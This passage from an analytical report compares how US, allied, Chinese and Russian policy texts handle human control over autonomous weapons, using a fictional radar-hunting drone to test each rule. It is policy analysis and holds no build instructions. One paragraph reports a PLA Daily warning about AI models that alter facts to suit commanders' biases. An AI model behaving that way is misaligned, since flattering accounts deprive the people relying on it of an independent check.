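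The wording partly supports each side. The central sentence about human judgment is the same in both versions, except that "shall" became "will". The clearest loosening is in the last row of the table. In 2012 the department exempted supervised defensive weapons only when they protected crewed platforms or installations. In 2023 it also exempted those that protect crewless vehicles, as long as the weapons target equipment rather than people. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that the change makes it easier to develop an armed robot dog.

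The older exemption fits the argument that democracies make exceptions to save their own soldiers, but the newer one doesn't, at least not directly, because nobody is aboard the boat. The desire to protect expensive equipment or keep up with a rival's drones explains the newer exemption better.

The waiver became looser too. The 2012 text allowed the deputy secretary to waive the senior review's requirements "with the exception of the requirement for a legal review". The 2023 clause has no such exception. This may have little practical effect, because the department separately requires the armed services to conduct legal reviews, and the waiver doesn't cover that requirement. But under a waiver, the senior officials would no longer have to confirm that the legal review was complete.

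In 2023 the department deleted a sentence about lost communications from its 2012 exemption for semi-autonomous weapons. The sentence required a weapon on an uncrewed platform to be designed so that, if it lost contact, it would not attack targets that an authorised person hadn't selected. The deletion is easier to misread because it removed a clear instruction to engineers but not the requirement for senior review. A Plover built to choose new targets after losing its link has an autonomous mode, so it needs that review under the current wording, as it did under the old one.

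Other changes made the rules stricter. The 2012 version set only a time limit on attacks, and in 2023 the department added a limit on geographic area. It also added the check on risks to non-targets, the new review for substantially modified weapons and the duties to test AI. The department replaced "human-supervised" with "operator-supervised", but the glossary defines an operator as a person, so the new term does not let software do the supervising.

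Klare's reading therefore holds for the exemptions and the waiver, while the official reading holds for the central standard. Neither reading gives much weight to the added checks, which would slow the process for any weapon still subject to it.

### The 2026 order to rewrite the directive

President Trump ordered another update on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defence secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to issue it and required a review every year after that. By early December no public report of a new directive had appeared. The department may have missed the deadline or issued the update without announcing it. The 2023 text remains the latest public version.

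The memorandum gives some indication of what the updated directive might contain. The update must be consistent with a policy of faster adoption and a requirement that AI be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The White House defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives, and controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. The memorandum contains neither the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" nor an instruction to remove it from the directive.

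The memorandum does emphasise the chain of command, and the updated directive is supposed to ensure that the military adopts AI systems that respect it. This complicates one way of telling regimes apart, because concern with who gives the orders was supposed to be a sign of rulers who fear their officers, and here a democracy's president shares it. He appears to be more worried about suppliers than about mutinous officers, though, since the same memorandum requires that no company be able to switch off or degrade an AI system that the military depends on.

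The memorandum also rescinds Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 and its associated guidance. The framework issued with Biden's memorandum had listed forbidden uses of AI, including removing humans from decisions critical to the president's use of nuclear weapons. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the replacement as a shift from prioritizing cautious governance to prioritizing speed of adoption. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* notes that the new memorandum revokes some of Biden's restrictions.

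Outsiders can enforce little in the memorandum. The White House ordered a classified annex, and a closing clause states that the document creates no right that anyone could enforce against the government in court. Such clauses are routine in presidential orders, but this one means that the memorandum, though published by a democracy, isn't open to legal challenge.

### The same drone under other countries' rules

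Other democracies differ from the United States first in which weapons they call autonomous. If a commander sends the Plover into its assigned area without a communications link, to attack any radar of two listed models, it counts as an autonomous weapon under the US definitions and needs senior review.

In a 2017 doctrine note on uncrewed aircraft, the UK Ministry of Defence reserved the word "autonomous" for systems that can understand higher-level intent and direction. The Plover only matches what it detects to a list, so it would have been classed as automated. The British government also promised not to develop fully autonomous weapons, but the definition was so demanding that the promise ruled out almost nothing. The ministry's more useful *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, and accepts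 either live supervision or limits that people set in advance. The Plover could meet this requirement through preset limits. A 2024 directive, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, requires each defence organisation to appoint a senior officer responsible for AI.

In a 2021 opinion, France's Defence Ethics Committee rejected fully autonomous lethal weapons, which it defined as systems that could change their own rules of operation and act without any assessment by the military command. It accepted lethal weapons with some autonomous functions, subject to conditions on command, control and competence. The Plover can't rewrite its target list, so it would probably belong in the accepted group, even though American officials would have to review it twice.

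Two Dutch advisory councils took a third approach in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2015), written at their government's request. They defined an autonomous weapon as one that selects and attacks targets matching set criteria, after a person has decided to deploy it knowing that no one can stop the attack. The Plover fits this definition almost exactly. The councils argued that such a weapon can still be under meaningful human control, because people choose the targets, the weapon and the conditions before launch, in what they called "the wider loop". They therefore didn't take the supposedly stricter phrase to require a person to watch the strike.

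At the UN talks on autonomous weapons in 2019, Australia described its approach as a "system of control" that runs from design, testing and legal review through training and orders to evaluation after an attack, so control does not depend on a single approval. Japan's defence ministry published guidelines in 2025 for AI in the research and development of military equipment, a stage when design changes are still inexpensive. Under the guidelines, the ministry sorts projects by risk, sends the high-risk ones to legal and technical review, and rules out lethal weapons that operate with no human involvement.

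India, which V-Dem classifies as an electoral autocracy, launched a framework in 2024 for evaluating whether military AI is trustworthy. Its five principles cover reliability, safety, transparency, fairness and privacy, but none requires a person to make any decision about using force. South Korea hosted the 2024 summit that produced a non-binding *Blueprint for Action* on military AI, but its general AI law, in force since January 2026, exempts AI used only for defence or national security. The European Union's AI Act has a similar exemption. Israel has no known public counterpart to the American directive, despite its long experience with weapons such as the Harpy.

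NATO's 2021 principles come closest to a common text. They cover lawfulness, responsibility, explainability, reliability, governability and the reduction of bias. Several follow the Pentagon's 2020 principles almost word for word. The Pentagon's principles call for AI to have "explicit, well-defined uses" and NATO's call for "explicit, well-defined use cases", and both then promise testing across the entire life cycle. Copying within the alliance is a simpler and more likely explanation for such similar wording than the fact that the allies all hold elections.

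The table applies the six comparison questions to these texts. "Not public" means that either the rule is secret or no rule exists. The non-U.S. entries describe documents from 2015 to 2025, and governments may have revised some of them since.

| Text | 1. Who acts? | 2. At what stage? | 3. Does it bind? | 4. Limits on target, place and time | 5. Who tests and approves? | 6. Who outside can check? |
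|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Commanders and operators | Design, approval and use | Yes, inside the department, with waivers | Commanders set time and area; supervised defensive weapons are exempt only against equipment | Military testers; three senior officials, twice | Anyone can read the text; results of reviews not public |
| United Kingdom, policy (2022) and directive (2024) | People suited to the context | Live supervision or limits set beforehand | The 2024 directive binds the ministry | Depend on context; figures not public | Defence organisations, with a senior officer responsible for AI | Anyone can read the texts; Parliament can question ministers |
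| France, ethics committee (2021) | The military command | Before and during use | No, it is advice to the minister | No weapon that rewrites its own rules; figures not public | Committee recommends conditions; approvals not public | Anyone can read the opinion |
| Netherlands, advisory councils (2015) | The commander who deploys the weapon | Mainly before launch | No, it is advice to the government | Target criteria set beforehand; figures not public | Legal review of new weapons; results not public | Parliament can question ministers |
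| Australia, paper for UN talks (2019) | Different people at each stage | Design to evaluation after an attack | No, it describes existing controls | Set by orders; details not public | Testers, trainers and lawyers | Anyone can read the paper |
| Japan, development guidelines (2025) | Ministry reviewers and developers | Research and development | Internal ministry guidance | No lethal weapon without human involvement; figures not public | Legal and technical reviewers for high-risk projects | Anyone can read the guidelines |
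| South Korea, summit blueprint (2024) | People in general | Not specified | No | None | Left to each state; national rules not public | Anyone can read the blueprint |
| India, evaluation framework (2024) | Not specified in the principles | Evaluation of the system | Guidance for the armed forces | None in the principles | Evaluators; approvals not public | Anyone can read the principles |
| Israel | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public |
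| NATO, principles (2021) | People in general, through "appropriate human-machine interaction" | Whole life cycle | Political commitment by allies | Defined uses, with no figures | Left to each ally | Anyone can read the principles |

### Differences between democracies, and between administrations

The columns on binding force and approval vary most. The American text requires three officials to approve a weapon twice, while the French and Dutch texts are advice that a minister can ignore. Israel scores well above many countries on V-Dem's democracy measures but publishes less than any other country in the table. The spread is wider if India counts as a democracy, as its constitution would suggest.

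Some of the variation comes from the type of document. Comparing a Pentagon directive with a French ethics committee's opinion exaggerates the difference between the two countries, because the French armed forces must also have internal procedures for buying weapons. Military capability probably explains some of the rest, since the United States has many autonomous programmes to manage.

None of the texts gives a number for acceptable error or requires a person to approve every strike by every weapon. If the accountability argument is right, democracies should have stricter target limits and tests. The texts show traces of both, such as the American exemptions, which favor equipment over people as targets. But the secrecy argument, that democracies publish general principles and keep the details secret, fits more of the table.

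The American record is a second test, because the constitution has stayed the same while the party in the White House has changed three times. The Obama administration wrote the directive, and the first Trump administration made only administrative edits in 2017. The Defense Department under Biden then added both checks and exemptions but kept the central standard. The public wording about human judgment has barely changed in 14 years.

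The surrounding policy changed much more. Between Biden's memorandum of October 2024 and Trump's of June 2026, the White House went from listing forbidden uses to ordering the removal of barriers to adoption. Elections changed the priorities while the constitution stayed the same. The fall in the country's Liberal Democracy Index over the same period, better AI and the war in Iran may also explain the change, and a single case can't separate these explanations. Still, if policy in one democracy can change this much between two presidents, a similar difference between an American text and a Chinese one would be weak evidence that regime type caused it.

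## What Chinese doctrine and military writing say about human control

China has no known public counterpart to the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, so outsiders have to rely on a few diplomatic papers, some military textbooks and thousands of newspaper articles. Almost none of these sources bind Chinese officers, and some reveal much more than others about what China's leaders think.

### Which texts carry authority

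Government position papers come first because they commit the state, if only politically, though diplomats write them mainly for other governments. Textbooks come next. The best known is the 2020 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, from the National Defense University of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). It shows what the army teaches its senior officers, but it isn't an order.

PLA Daily ranks third. It is the newspaper of the Central Military Commission, the Communist Party body that runs the armed forces, and nothing appears in it without authorisation. In *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (2026), Jaehwan Lim therefore treats its articles as evidence of positions the institution has approved rather than of officers' private views.

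Papers by individual officers carry the least weight, though an author's job can add some. For example, *PLA Daily translation reflections on warfare brought by AGI* attributes a January 2025 article to two members of the college that trains the PLA's most senior commanders.

Metcalf (2022), in *The PRC considers military AI ethics*, found no public official policy on the subject and gave two reasons: the PLA treats its plans for new technology as state secrets, and only the Party may recommend policy. A Chinese researcher who worries about accountability for autonomous weapons will therefore summarise Western scholars who share the worry and leave readers to draw the conclusion.

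Metcalf's example is a 2021 article by scientists at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology. The PLA paid for the research, and the scientists cited only foreign work. They concluded that the best weapon system for now combines people and machines, because this keeps the safety and stability of human judgment. Metcalf's way of reading such articles is plausible but hard to check, because an author who simply found more literature in English would produce the same bibliography.

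### How much PLA writers would delegate

*The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (Pollpeter and Kerrigan, 2021), a study for the US research organisation CNA, analysed 52 articles from six Chinese outlets, 69% of them from PLA Daily. The articles discuss what the PLA calls intelligentized warfare, in which AI shapes command, weapons and decisions. The sample runs from 18 October 2017, when Xi Jinping told a Party congress that the army would speed up "military intelligentization", to December 2020.

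Most of the writers kept people in command, especially at the strategic level, where someone has to decide when to start fighting, what plan to follow and when to stop. At the tactical level, most gave people only limited control over the machines.

Chinese military writers disagreed about how much control people should keep. One wanted commanders at every level to make the decisions and issue the combat orders personally, and thought total autonomy would be "a disaster for the whole human race". Two others wanted people to choose the targets and assign the mission, then let the weapons scout, strike and assess the damage by themselves. A minority expected machines to replace people completely, because war would become too fast and complex for humans.

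These positions lead to different uses of the Plover. The first writer would want a commander to order each launch personally. The two in the middle could let the drone search its box without a communications link. The minority would eventually let software decide whether to launch it. Everyone except the minority could truthfully claim that humans remain in command.

Pollpeter and Kerrigan concluded from the disagreement that the PLA had not yet reached an official understanding of the subject. A 2021 PLA Daily column described by Metcalf supports their conclusion. One contributor, Liang, expected uncrewed systems to eventually do nearly all the fighting. The other, Hong, replied that people must keep the "right to fire". Hong cited civilians killed by American drones and appealed to the law of war rather than the authority of the Party.

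Hong's side has since become more prominent in PLA Daily, mostly because the newspaper publishes far more about AI. Jaehwan Lim searched its issues from January 2018 to June 2026 for articles stating that the human commander keeps the final decision, or responsibility for it. He found 45 in 2018 and 153 in 2025, a 3.4-fold increase. The number of articles linking AI to command also roughly tripled, so the share of them that included such a statement rose only slightly. Lim counted key phrases, so an article that used "human-in-the-loop" could be included whether its author meant a person who approves each strike or one who approves the campaign.

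### The argument that people decide wars

In 1938, Mao Zedong wrote that weapons are important in war but that people decide its outcome. This idea appears to have influenced many of the writers in CNA's sample. They argue that people will still have to design, build and manage intelligent weapons, that war is a struggle to influence a human enemy, and that machines lack ingenuity. One adds that the PLA's past victories over stronger opponents depended on flexible tactics that no machine could have invented.

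This argument supports human control less than it seems to, because it is about what wins wars. It gives a commander a reason to value good officers but doesn't settle who must approve a strike. If design and planning count as the human contribution, a Plover with no link to an operator easily qualifies as being under human control, because people chose the radars and drew the search area.

A June 2020 PLA Daily article called human control of AI "the core of intelligent operations". But as Pollpeter and Kerrigan read it, the article also said that people might have no direct part in the fighting, and would instead make the weapons, plan the operations and devise the tactics.

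The same ambiguity appears in a PLA Daily article published on 31 December 2024. According to The Star's *China’s military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025), the article argued that AI lacks self-awareness and must remain a tool guided by human judgment. DT Next reports that it recommended a model in which "humans plan and AI executes". The article also reserved final decisions for people. The machine can choose when to fire if people decide only on the plan, but it can do little more than aim if they decide on each strike.

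Some Chinese proposals imply that the limit could be temporary. An article from NDU Press (2025), the publisher of the US National Defense University, describes proposals to introduce AI into command in phases. In the first, a commander planning an operation could ask a language model about similar wars in history. In the second, models would write the reconnaissance plans, the firing plans and even entire operational plans. Under these proposals, people remain necessary because current AI is not good enough, so their role could shrink as AI improves. Hong's argument from the law of war would still apply to more capable AI.

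### What the Party gains from people, and from machines

The Communist Party's control of the PLA extends into its units, where political commissars represent the Party and share leadership with the military commander. Party committees make the major decisions. In *Should Modern Western Militaries Have Political Commissars?* (2026), Yuhan Lim, a major in Singapore's army, notes the usual criticism that this system slows decisions and undermines military professionalism. Lim thinks a well-designed version could link military results more closely to political goals.

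Party control gives the PLA one reason to keep people involved. A commissar can question an officer, report him or have him removed, but has no such power over a classifier. Metcalf writes that PLA doctrine does not accept handing control to software, which the operator of an autonomous weapon does at some point. He sees the PLA's main problem as getting the benefits of autonomy while giving the Party the absolute control it demands. Pollpeter and Kerrigan add that machines could reduce the military value of political indoctrination, which the PLA has long considered an advantage over its opponents.

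The same distrust of officers underlies the case for central automation. In January 2026, the defence ministry announced investigations into Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, its chief of joint staff. Only two of the commission's seven members remained, Xi and a career discipline inspector who has never commanded troops in the field. In *Foreign Affairs* that March, Sam Bresnick, Emelia Probasco and Cole McFaul argued, partly from PLA purchasing notices, that China's leaders may use decision-support systems to compensate for commanders they don't fully trust.

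The first of Jaehwan Lim's two objections is that PLA Daily has published almost no support for the idea of replacing commanders. Pollpeter and Kerrigan also found no article that proposed AI as a remedy for an unprofessional officer corps. But this is weak evidence, because an author could hardly write in the commission's own newspaper that its chairman distrusts his generals.

His second, better objection is that officers who have watched their superiors disappear have a reason to exaggerate how ready their units are, and software that relies on their reports will overstate readiness too. In late 2025 the commission itself issued rules against "false war-preparedness" and "fabricated training results". Lim found well over a hundred PLA Daily articles that discussed AI alongside the integrity of data, but none that connected bad data to the purges. He limits the objection to systems that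 depend on human reporting. After a purge, a headquarters program that judges whether a brigade is ready to launch could be badly wrong, but the Plover's camera would work as well as before.

The two arguments about the Party can be reconciled. Xi could require a code from headquarters before any launch, then let the drone choose its own target. The Party would control the start of the attack without trusting the lieutenant watching the video. This is close to the most common view in CNA's sample, in which people are in charge at the highest levels of command and machines are largely in charge at the lowest.

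However, the Pentagon's directive also permits a commander's launch order to supply the human judgment, so this division of labour isn't distinctively Chinese. The published justifications don't reveal a political motive either. In Lim's collection, arguments based on operations and responsibility outnumber those based on Party control by more than 20 to one. He warns against taking that ratio at face value, because professional language can serve political purposes in the PLA. Officers can also use it to protect their jobs from both algorithms and commissars.

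### The weapons China proposes to ban

The most specific official text is China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), submitted to the UN talks on conventional weapons. China proposes to prohibit "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulate "acceptable" ones. It lists five basic characteristics of an unacceptable weapon:

- It carries a sufficiently lethal payload.
- No human intervenes in or controls it at any time during its task.
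- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
- It learns by itself and expands its abilities beyond human expectations.

China suggests a treaty banning weapons that have all five characteristics. The table applies that test to three versions of the Plover, each launched by a commander.

| Characteristic | Hunts two listed radar models, with no link | Dives on anything that moves, with no link and fixed software | Dives on anything that moves and learns as it goes, but has a remote off switch |
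|---|---|---|---|
| Lethal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No human control during the task | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless someone uses the switch |
| Impossible to stop | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kills regardless of target | No | Yes | Yes |
| Learns beyond expectations | No | No | Yes |
| Covered by the proposed ban | No | No | No |

The second drone would attack a school bus and nobody could recall it, but the ban wouldn't cover it because its software never changes. The drone would still be illegal, since international humanitarian law already prohibits indiscriminate attacks. For the same reason, a ban limited to weapons with all five characteristics would add little to existing law. Armies would also give up little by accepting it, because few generals want a weapon that they can't stop and that might attack their own troops.

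China can reply that it has still proposed a ban. It suggests modeling the ban on the Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons, a binding agreement, whereas the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive at any time. China also invites more specific criteria for autonomy and evolution, so negotiators could widen the definition.

China's description of acceptable weapons is also much stricter than its ban. They must always be under human control, and people must be able to suspend them at any time. A Plover with no link fails this requirement but has only three of the five unacceptable characteristics, so it fits neither category. Taken literally, the requirement is stricter than the American directive, which lets officials approve a drone that nobody can recall. But China weakens the requirement by letting each country decide its own measures and how to implement them.

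Democracies have proposed narrow bans too. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, a bulletin by disarmament campaigners, describes a rival paper in which Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden proposed to outlaw lethal weapons that operate "completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command". A commander launches each of the three drones in the table, so that ban probably wouldn't cover them either.

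The proposals differ more over the weapons that would remain legal. The Europeans wanted states to commit to appropriate human control over them, while China preferred to leave the matter to each state's discretion. China's preference could reflect an autocracy's dislike of outside scrutiny, but any country with a large weapons programme to protect would have the same preference.

### Official statements and army writing in 2025 and 2026

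China's later statements are less specific about weapons. In its *Working paper* (2025) for the same UN forum, China endorsed "people centered" AI, compliance with humanitarian law and fewer collateral casualties. The paper didn't repeat the five characteristics or call for human control of weapons.

The demand for human control returned in March 2026 in the English version of an answer by Jiang Bin, a defence ministry spokesperson. He had been asked about reports that the US military had demanded unrestricted use of American companies' AI. Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026) quotes the English version, in which all relevant weapon systems "must be put under human control". The Chinese text in the Ministry of National Defense's bilingual transcript, *人工智能军事应用应坚持由人主导、防止失控*, has no such clause. Jiang's principle in that text is that people should lead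 (由人主导) the military use of AI. Both versions warn against letting algorithms decide who lives and dies.

The mismatch between the Chinese and English texts may be an accident, since a translator could have added a stock diplomatic phrase. It still matters to anyone using the English text as evidence of what PLA officers have been told, because an officer reading the Chinese would learn that people should lead. A force that delegates tactical firing to machines can claim to meet that standard.

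In June 2026, China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, told a UN meeting that all relevant weapon systems should remain under human control at all times, according to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026). This is the broadest of the recent statements, but "relevant" could mean every autonomous weapon or only those China is willing to discuss.

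Writing for the army has continued to stress human judgment. PLA Daily's *作战指挥素养何以应对算法挑战* (3 December 2026), on how commanders can meet the challenge of algorithms, argues that algorithms compute quickly and find patterns, while people understand complex situations, make value judgments and bear the ultimate responsibility. PLA Daily's *军规先于算法* (2026), or "Military rules before algorithms", opens with the point that muskets, tanks and nuclear weapons did not change war through technology alone. That is a point about effectiveness, although the title suggests an article about restraint.

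PLA Daily has also recognised that human approval can fail. Liu (2026), in *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield*, reports the newspaper's warning about models that alter facts to suit their users' biases. A commander adds no independent check when he approves a plan that the software has fitted to his biases. This warning is more useful than another assertion that humans decide, because engineers can test models for sycophancy.

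Sizov (2026), in *Китайські військові підтверджують провідну роль штучного інтелекту у майбутніх війнах*, reports that Xi used a Politburo study session in July to call for wider military use of autonomous technology and AI. Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, who heads the PLA's Army Engineering University, then wrote in the journal *China Military Science* that algorithms should create optimal plans and AI should automate decisions in real time. In the same issue, researchers from his university and the National University of Defense Technology recommended strengthening joint decision-making by people and machines. Five years after Liang and Hong's exchange, some PLA authors still emphasized automating decisions while others emphasized people and machines making them together.

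### Secret rules and missing rules

The absence of a published rule could mean that the PLA keeps its rule secret or that it doesn't have one. There is some evidence for each. Chen reports in *Chinese scientists create and cage world’s first AI commander* that China forbids AI to lead the armed forces. Scientists at a National Defense University college gave a "virtual commander" supreme authority in war games, but confined it to a laboratory. If the prohibition comes from a written order, that order isn't public. Metcalf's account of PLA doctrine also suggests that some rule exists.

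On the other hand, the Central Military Commission's newspaper would be unlikely to print an open debate about the "right to fire" if the commission had already settled the matter. Most likely, the PLA has long had a firm rule that people command at the top, but in 2021 it still had no settled rule about who or what may fire at the lowest level. It may have adopted one since.

The table puts the six comparison questions to the Chinese texts and separates what they contain from what remains unknown.

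| Question | Published answer | No rule, or no published rule? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Who acts? | "Human beings" in diplomatic papers; the commander in PLA Daily | Orders may name a rank or post, but none is public |
| 2. At what stage? | Planning and the final decision, with the power to suspend an acceptable weapon at any time | Possibly no settled rule on tactical firing as of 2021; unknown since |
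| 3. Does it bind? | No; the texts are proposals, statements and commentary | Binding internal rules probably exist, at least for high command |
| 4. Limits on target, place and time | Humanitarian law in general, with no figures | Unknown; rules of engagement are secret |
| 5. Who tests and approves? | Each country decides; no Chinese approval body named | Some testing exists, but its rules and results aren't public |
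| 6. Who outside can check? | Anyone can read the papers; no outside body has a published power to enforce them | Probably no rule, because the Party keeps control of the army to itself |

*China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a study by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that Chinese experts worried that the PLA's military standards and its testing and evaluation practices were not robust enough. Some of their other concerns, such as how to build trustworthy AI, resemble problems the US military faces.

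Compared with the American directive, the Chinese texts are weakest on the third and fifth questions. They contain no procedure, name no official who must approve a weapon, and describe no waiver that a critic could object to. But Israel publishes no more than China on any of the six questions, and the French and Dutch advice doesn't bind a minister either. China differs most clearly from all of these countries on the sixth question, but that question largely restates the definition of its regime.

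## What Russian doctrine and military writing say about human control

Unlike China, Russia has announced a military document devoted to weapons that use AI. It has also told the UN, in a series of papers, which forms of human control it accepts. Most of these forms have a counterpart in the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, but Russia insists that each state choose for itself which to use.

### The 2022 Concept

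In 2022 Russia adopted a concept for how its armed forces should develop and use weapons with AI. Official references to it are brief. In a 2025 submission to the UN, Russia asserted that its forces strictly follow humanitarian law, then gave the concept's title and year without quoting from it.

According to the Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* (2026), the concept sets out internal guidelines for human accountability in systems that use AI. *Russian military debates AI development and use* (Bendett, 2023) mentions a defence ministry document, released in March 2023, that establishes human control over many aspects of military AI. Bendett calls it the ministry's only official public document on the use of AI across the military. This document is probably the concept itself or a version of it for publication, since the subject matches and the dates are close.

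These summaries are decent evidence that the ministry officially favours human control, but they contain almost nothing about procedure, such as who approves a weapon, what a test has to show, or what happens to an officer who ignores the guidelines.

Other Russian documents don't fill the gap. *High Hopes Amid Hard Realities* (Zysk, 2023) lists two 2014 concepts for combat robots and notes that many of the strategic documents on military AI remain classified. Russia's national code of AI ethics, approved in 2021, covers only civilian uses. A ten-year defence plan unveiled in 2024 has a separate section on AI, which Defense News (*Russian defense plan kicks off separate AI development push*, 2024) took as a sign that Moscow wants to field autonomous weapons.

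### What Russia tells the UN

The Russian Federation's *Considerations for the report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2021) commits the country to human control over autonomous weapons, however advanced they become. It leaves the "forms and methods" of control to each state and adds that direct operation isn't the only effective kind.

Russia holds the official who gives an autonomous weapon its task and orders its use responsible for that use. That official should understand how the weapon works, decide whether its use is appropriate, and plan how to use it. For the Plover, the fictional radar-hunting drone, that official would be the battalion commander who authorises the launch, not the operator watching the video. Russia also holds developers and manufacturers responsible for their own decisions.

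Russia has said less about what the weapons are for. In a working paper published by UNODA (2019), the UN's disarmament office, Russia listed potential uses including destroying military targets, guarding sites such as nuclear power plants and dams, and eliminating terrorist groups. The last would be the hardest to turn into software settings, because a radar can be identified by its appearance but a member of a terrorist group can't.

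By 2024 Russia had expanded its remarks on human control into a list of eight means of exercising it, which it repeated in 2025 and, with small changes of wording, in June 2026. Russia wrote in 2024 that control "can be exercised" by these means, but did not say how many a weapon needs. A Plover with no communications link could satisfy seven of the eight, including a fixed target list, a bounded search area, a tested classifier and a trained crew, and lack only a way for anyone to intervene.

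The 2024 and 2025 papers contain a firmer statement, that a weapon's control system "should provide for intervention" by a human operator "or the upper-level control system", up to complete deactivation. This appears to rule out the Plover with no link. But the upper-level control system could be a computer, so one machine might supervise another. The English text is an unofficial translation, and the phrase may mean a higher headquarters.

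In a separate list of ways to reduce risk, Russia suggests its strictest measure, that an operator continuously monitor the weapon and be able to end its mission in an emergency. However, it says only that the listed measures "could" help. Russia's latest paper (Russian Federation, 2026) omits continuous monitoring but refers readers to the 2025 submission for its principles, so the omission may not be a change of policy.

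Russia's definition of a lethal autonomous weapon also limits what its 2024 commitments cover. It includes only fully autonomous weapons "other than ordnance" that work "without any involvement of the operator". The Plover would probably fall outside the definition because it destroys itself along with its target and so may count as ordnance. It might also fall outside because a crew has to launch it. The 2025 paper applies nearly the same controls to all weapons and military equipment with AI, which closes most of this gap.

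### The eight means beside the American directive

The table compares Russia's list with the 2023 version of the directive.

| Means of control in the Russian papers | Closest requirement in Directive 3000.09 | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Greater reliability and fault tolerance | A senior official oversees the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability | The US assigns the job to someone; neither publishes a figure |
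| Limits on types of target | No general limit, but supervised defensive weapons avoid senior review only if they attack equipment | Russia offers a general tool; the US uses target type to decide who must approve |
| Limits on duration, area and scale | The attack must fit the time and area the commander intended | The US also requires the weapon to stop or get more input if it can't comply; it has no separate limit on scale |
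| Timely intervention and deactivation | The "governable" principle includes the ability to disengage or deactivate | Similar, and both leave room for weapons that no person can recall |
| Testing in real operating conditions | Realistic tests against adversaries who adapt, and new tests after changes | The US requirement is more detailed and is mandatory |
| Only trained people may operate the system | Before fielding, testers show that trained people can exercise judgment with the actual controls | The US tests the controls as well as the people |
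| Control over production of parts and the whole product | No direct counterpart | The US leaves this to ordinary purchasing rules |
| Control over dismantling and disposal | No direct counterpart | Disposal has little to do with how a weapon chooses targets |

The first six rows are close in substance. The American text is stricter mainly because it requires measures that the Russian text leaves optional and assigns officials to check them. Russia's UN papers contain nothing comparable to the American senior reviews. Part of that difference comes from comparing a diplomatic submission with an internal order, and the full text of the Russian concept would be a fairer match for the directive.

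Russia's disagreement with Western governments is largely about vocabulary. According to Zysk, Russia once officially held that losing "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons was inadmissible, though it also argued that nobody could define "meaningful" without politicising the issue. By 2021 it dismissed the phrase as generally irrelevant to law. In 2025 it also rejected "context-appropriate human control and judgement", along with predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. Reliability, traceability and "responsible" use of AI, to which Russia also objects, are three of the Pentagon's five ethical principles.

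Russia's rejection of the word "reliability" is odd, because "increased reliability" comes first in its own list. The two positions are compatible if Russia accepts reliability as an engineering aim but doesn't want other governments to use it as a standard for judging Russian weapons. Russia stated this worry in its 2026 paper, asking who would decide whether a state's use of AI is "responsible", and by what criteria.

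### Commanders, machines and the Russian debate

Defence ministry officials have promised that people will decide whether to fire, while predicting that machines will do the fighting. At a 2022 arms forum, Vasily Yelistratov, head of the ministry's AI directorate, told TASS (2022), the state news agency, that "a war of the future is a war of machines". A year later Alexander Osadchuk, who ran the ministry's innovation directorate, said in a television interview reported by TASS that AI could identify things and advise on decisions but would never have the right to use weapons.

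Both men could be right if a commander orders an attack and robots carry it out. The harder problem is how much the commander still decides once the robots act faster than he can. Bendett, an analyst of the Russian military, reports that officials reserve the final decision for the human commander, but he doubts a person can reliably make the correct decision as combat speeds up.

Some Russian writers expect the human role to shrink to supervision. People would watch the battlefield, analyse the decisions that robots have made and monitor the issuing of attack commands, which they would no longer have to give themselves. Other experts quoted by Bendett think the Russian military intends to hand combat decisions to machines entirely. In 2020 the deputy director of the Advanced Research Foundation, a state agency for high-risk military research, predicted that robots would eventually replace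 human fighters because they act faster, more accurately and more selectively.

Defenders of the human commander argue that a neural network learns from what experts know and what manuals contain, so its solutions stay within those limits. They say a commander under stress may try something risky and inventive that no manual describes, drawing on a lifetime of experience that "does not fit into any computer program in principle". Like the Chinese argument that machines lack ingenuity, this is a claim about whether humans or machines fight better. It gives no reason to keep a person in charge of a task that AI does well, such as recognising two models of radar.

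The ministry researchers Bendett describes treat setting a system's goals as a job for humans alone today, but expect that people could transfer more of their functions to AI as it becomes more scalable. On that view, the human role in setting goals depends on the technology, and no principle would prevent that role from shrinking.

*A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare* (Puranen and Kukkola, 2025) compares Russian and Chinese military journals from January 2014 to October 2024. Some Russian authors in those journals expect the most advanced robots to choose targets, act on them independently and operate in swarms. Since the early 2020s, Russian scholars have also raised ethical risks. They expect autonomous combat robots to take 10 to 15 years to develop, so much of the enthusiasm is about weapons they consider distant.

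Puranen and Kukkola caution that these debates don't fully match how the ministry prepares for war. Neither an officer's prediction in a journal nor Osadchuk's "never" on television is a policy or an order. Puranen and Kukkola also found that Russian terms for the changing character of war are more varied and contested than the Chinese ones, which the Communist Party and the army's leadership define. The amount of open disagreement can thus differ between two autocracies.

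### A claim to great-power status

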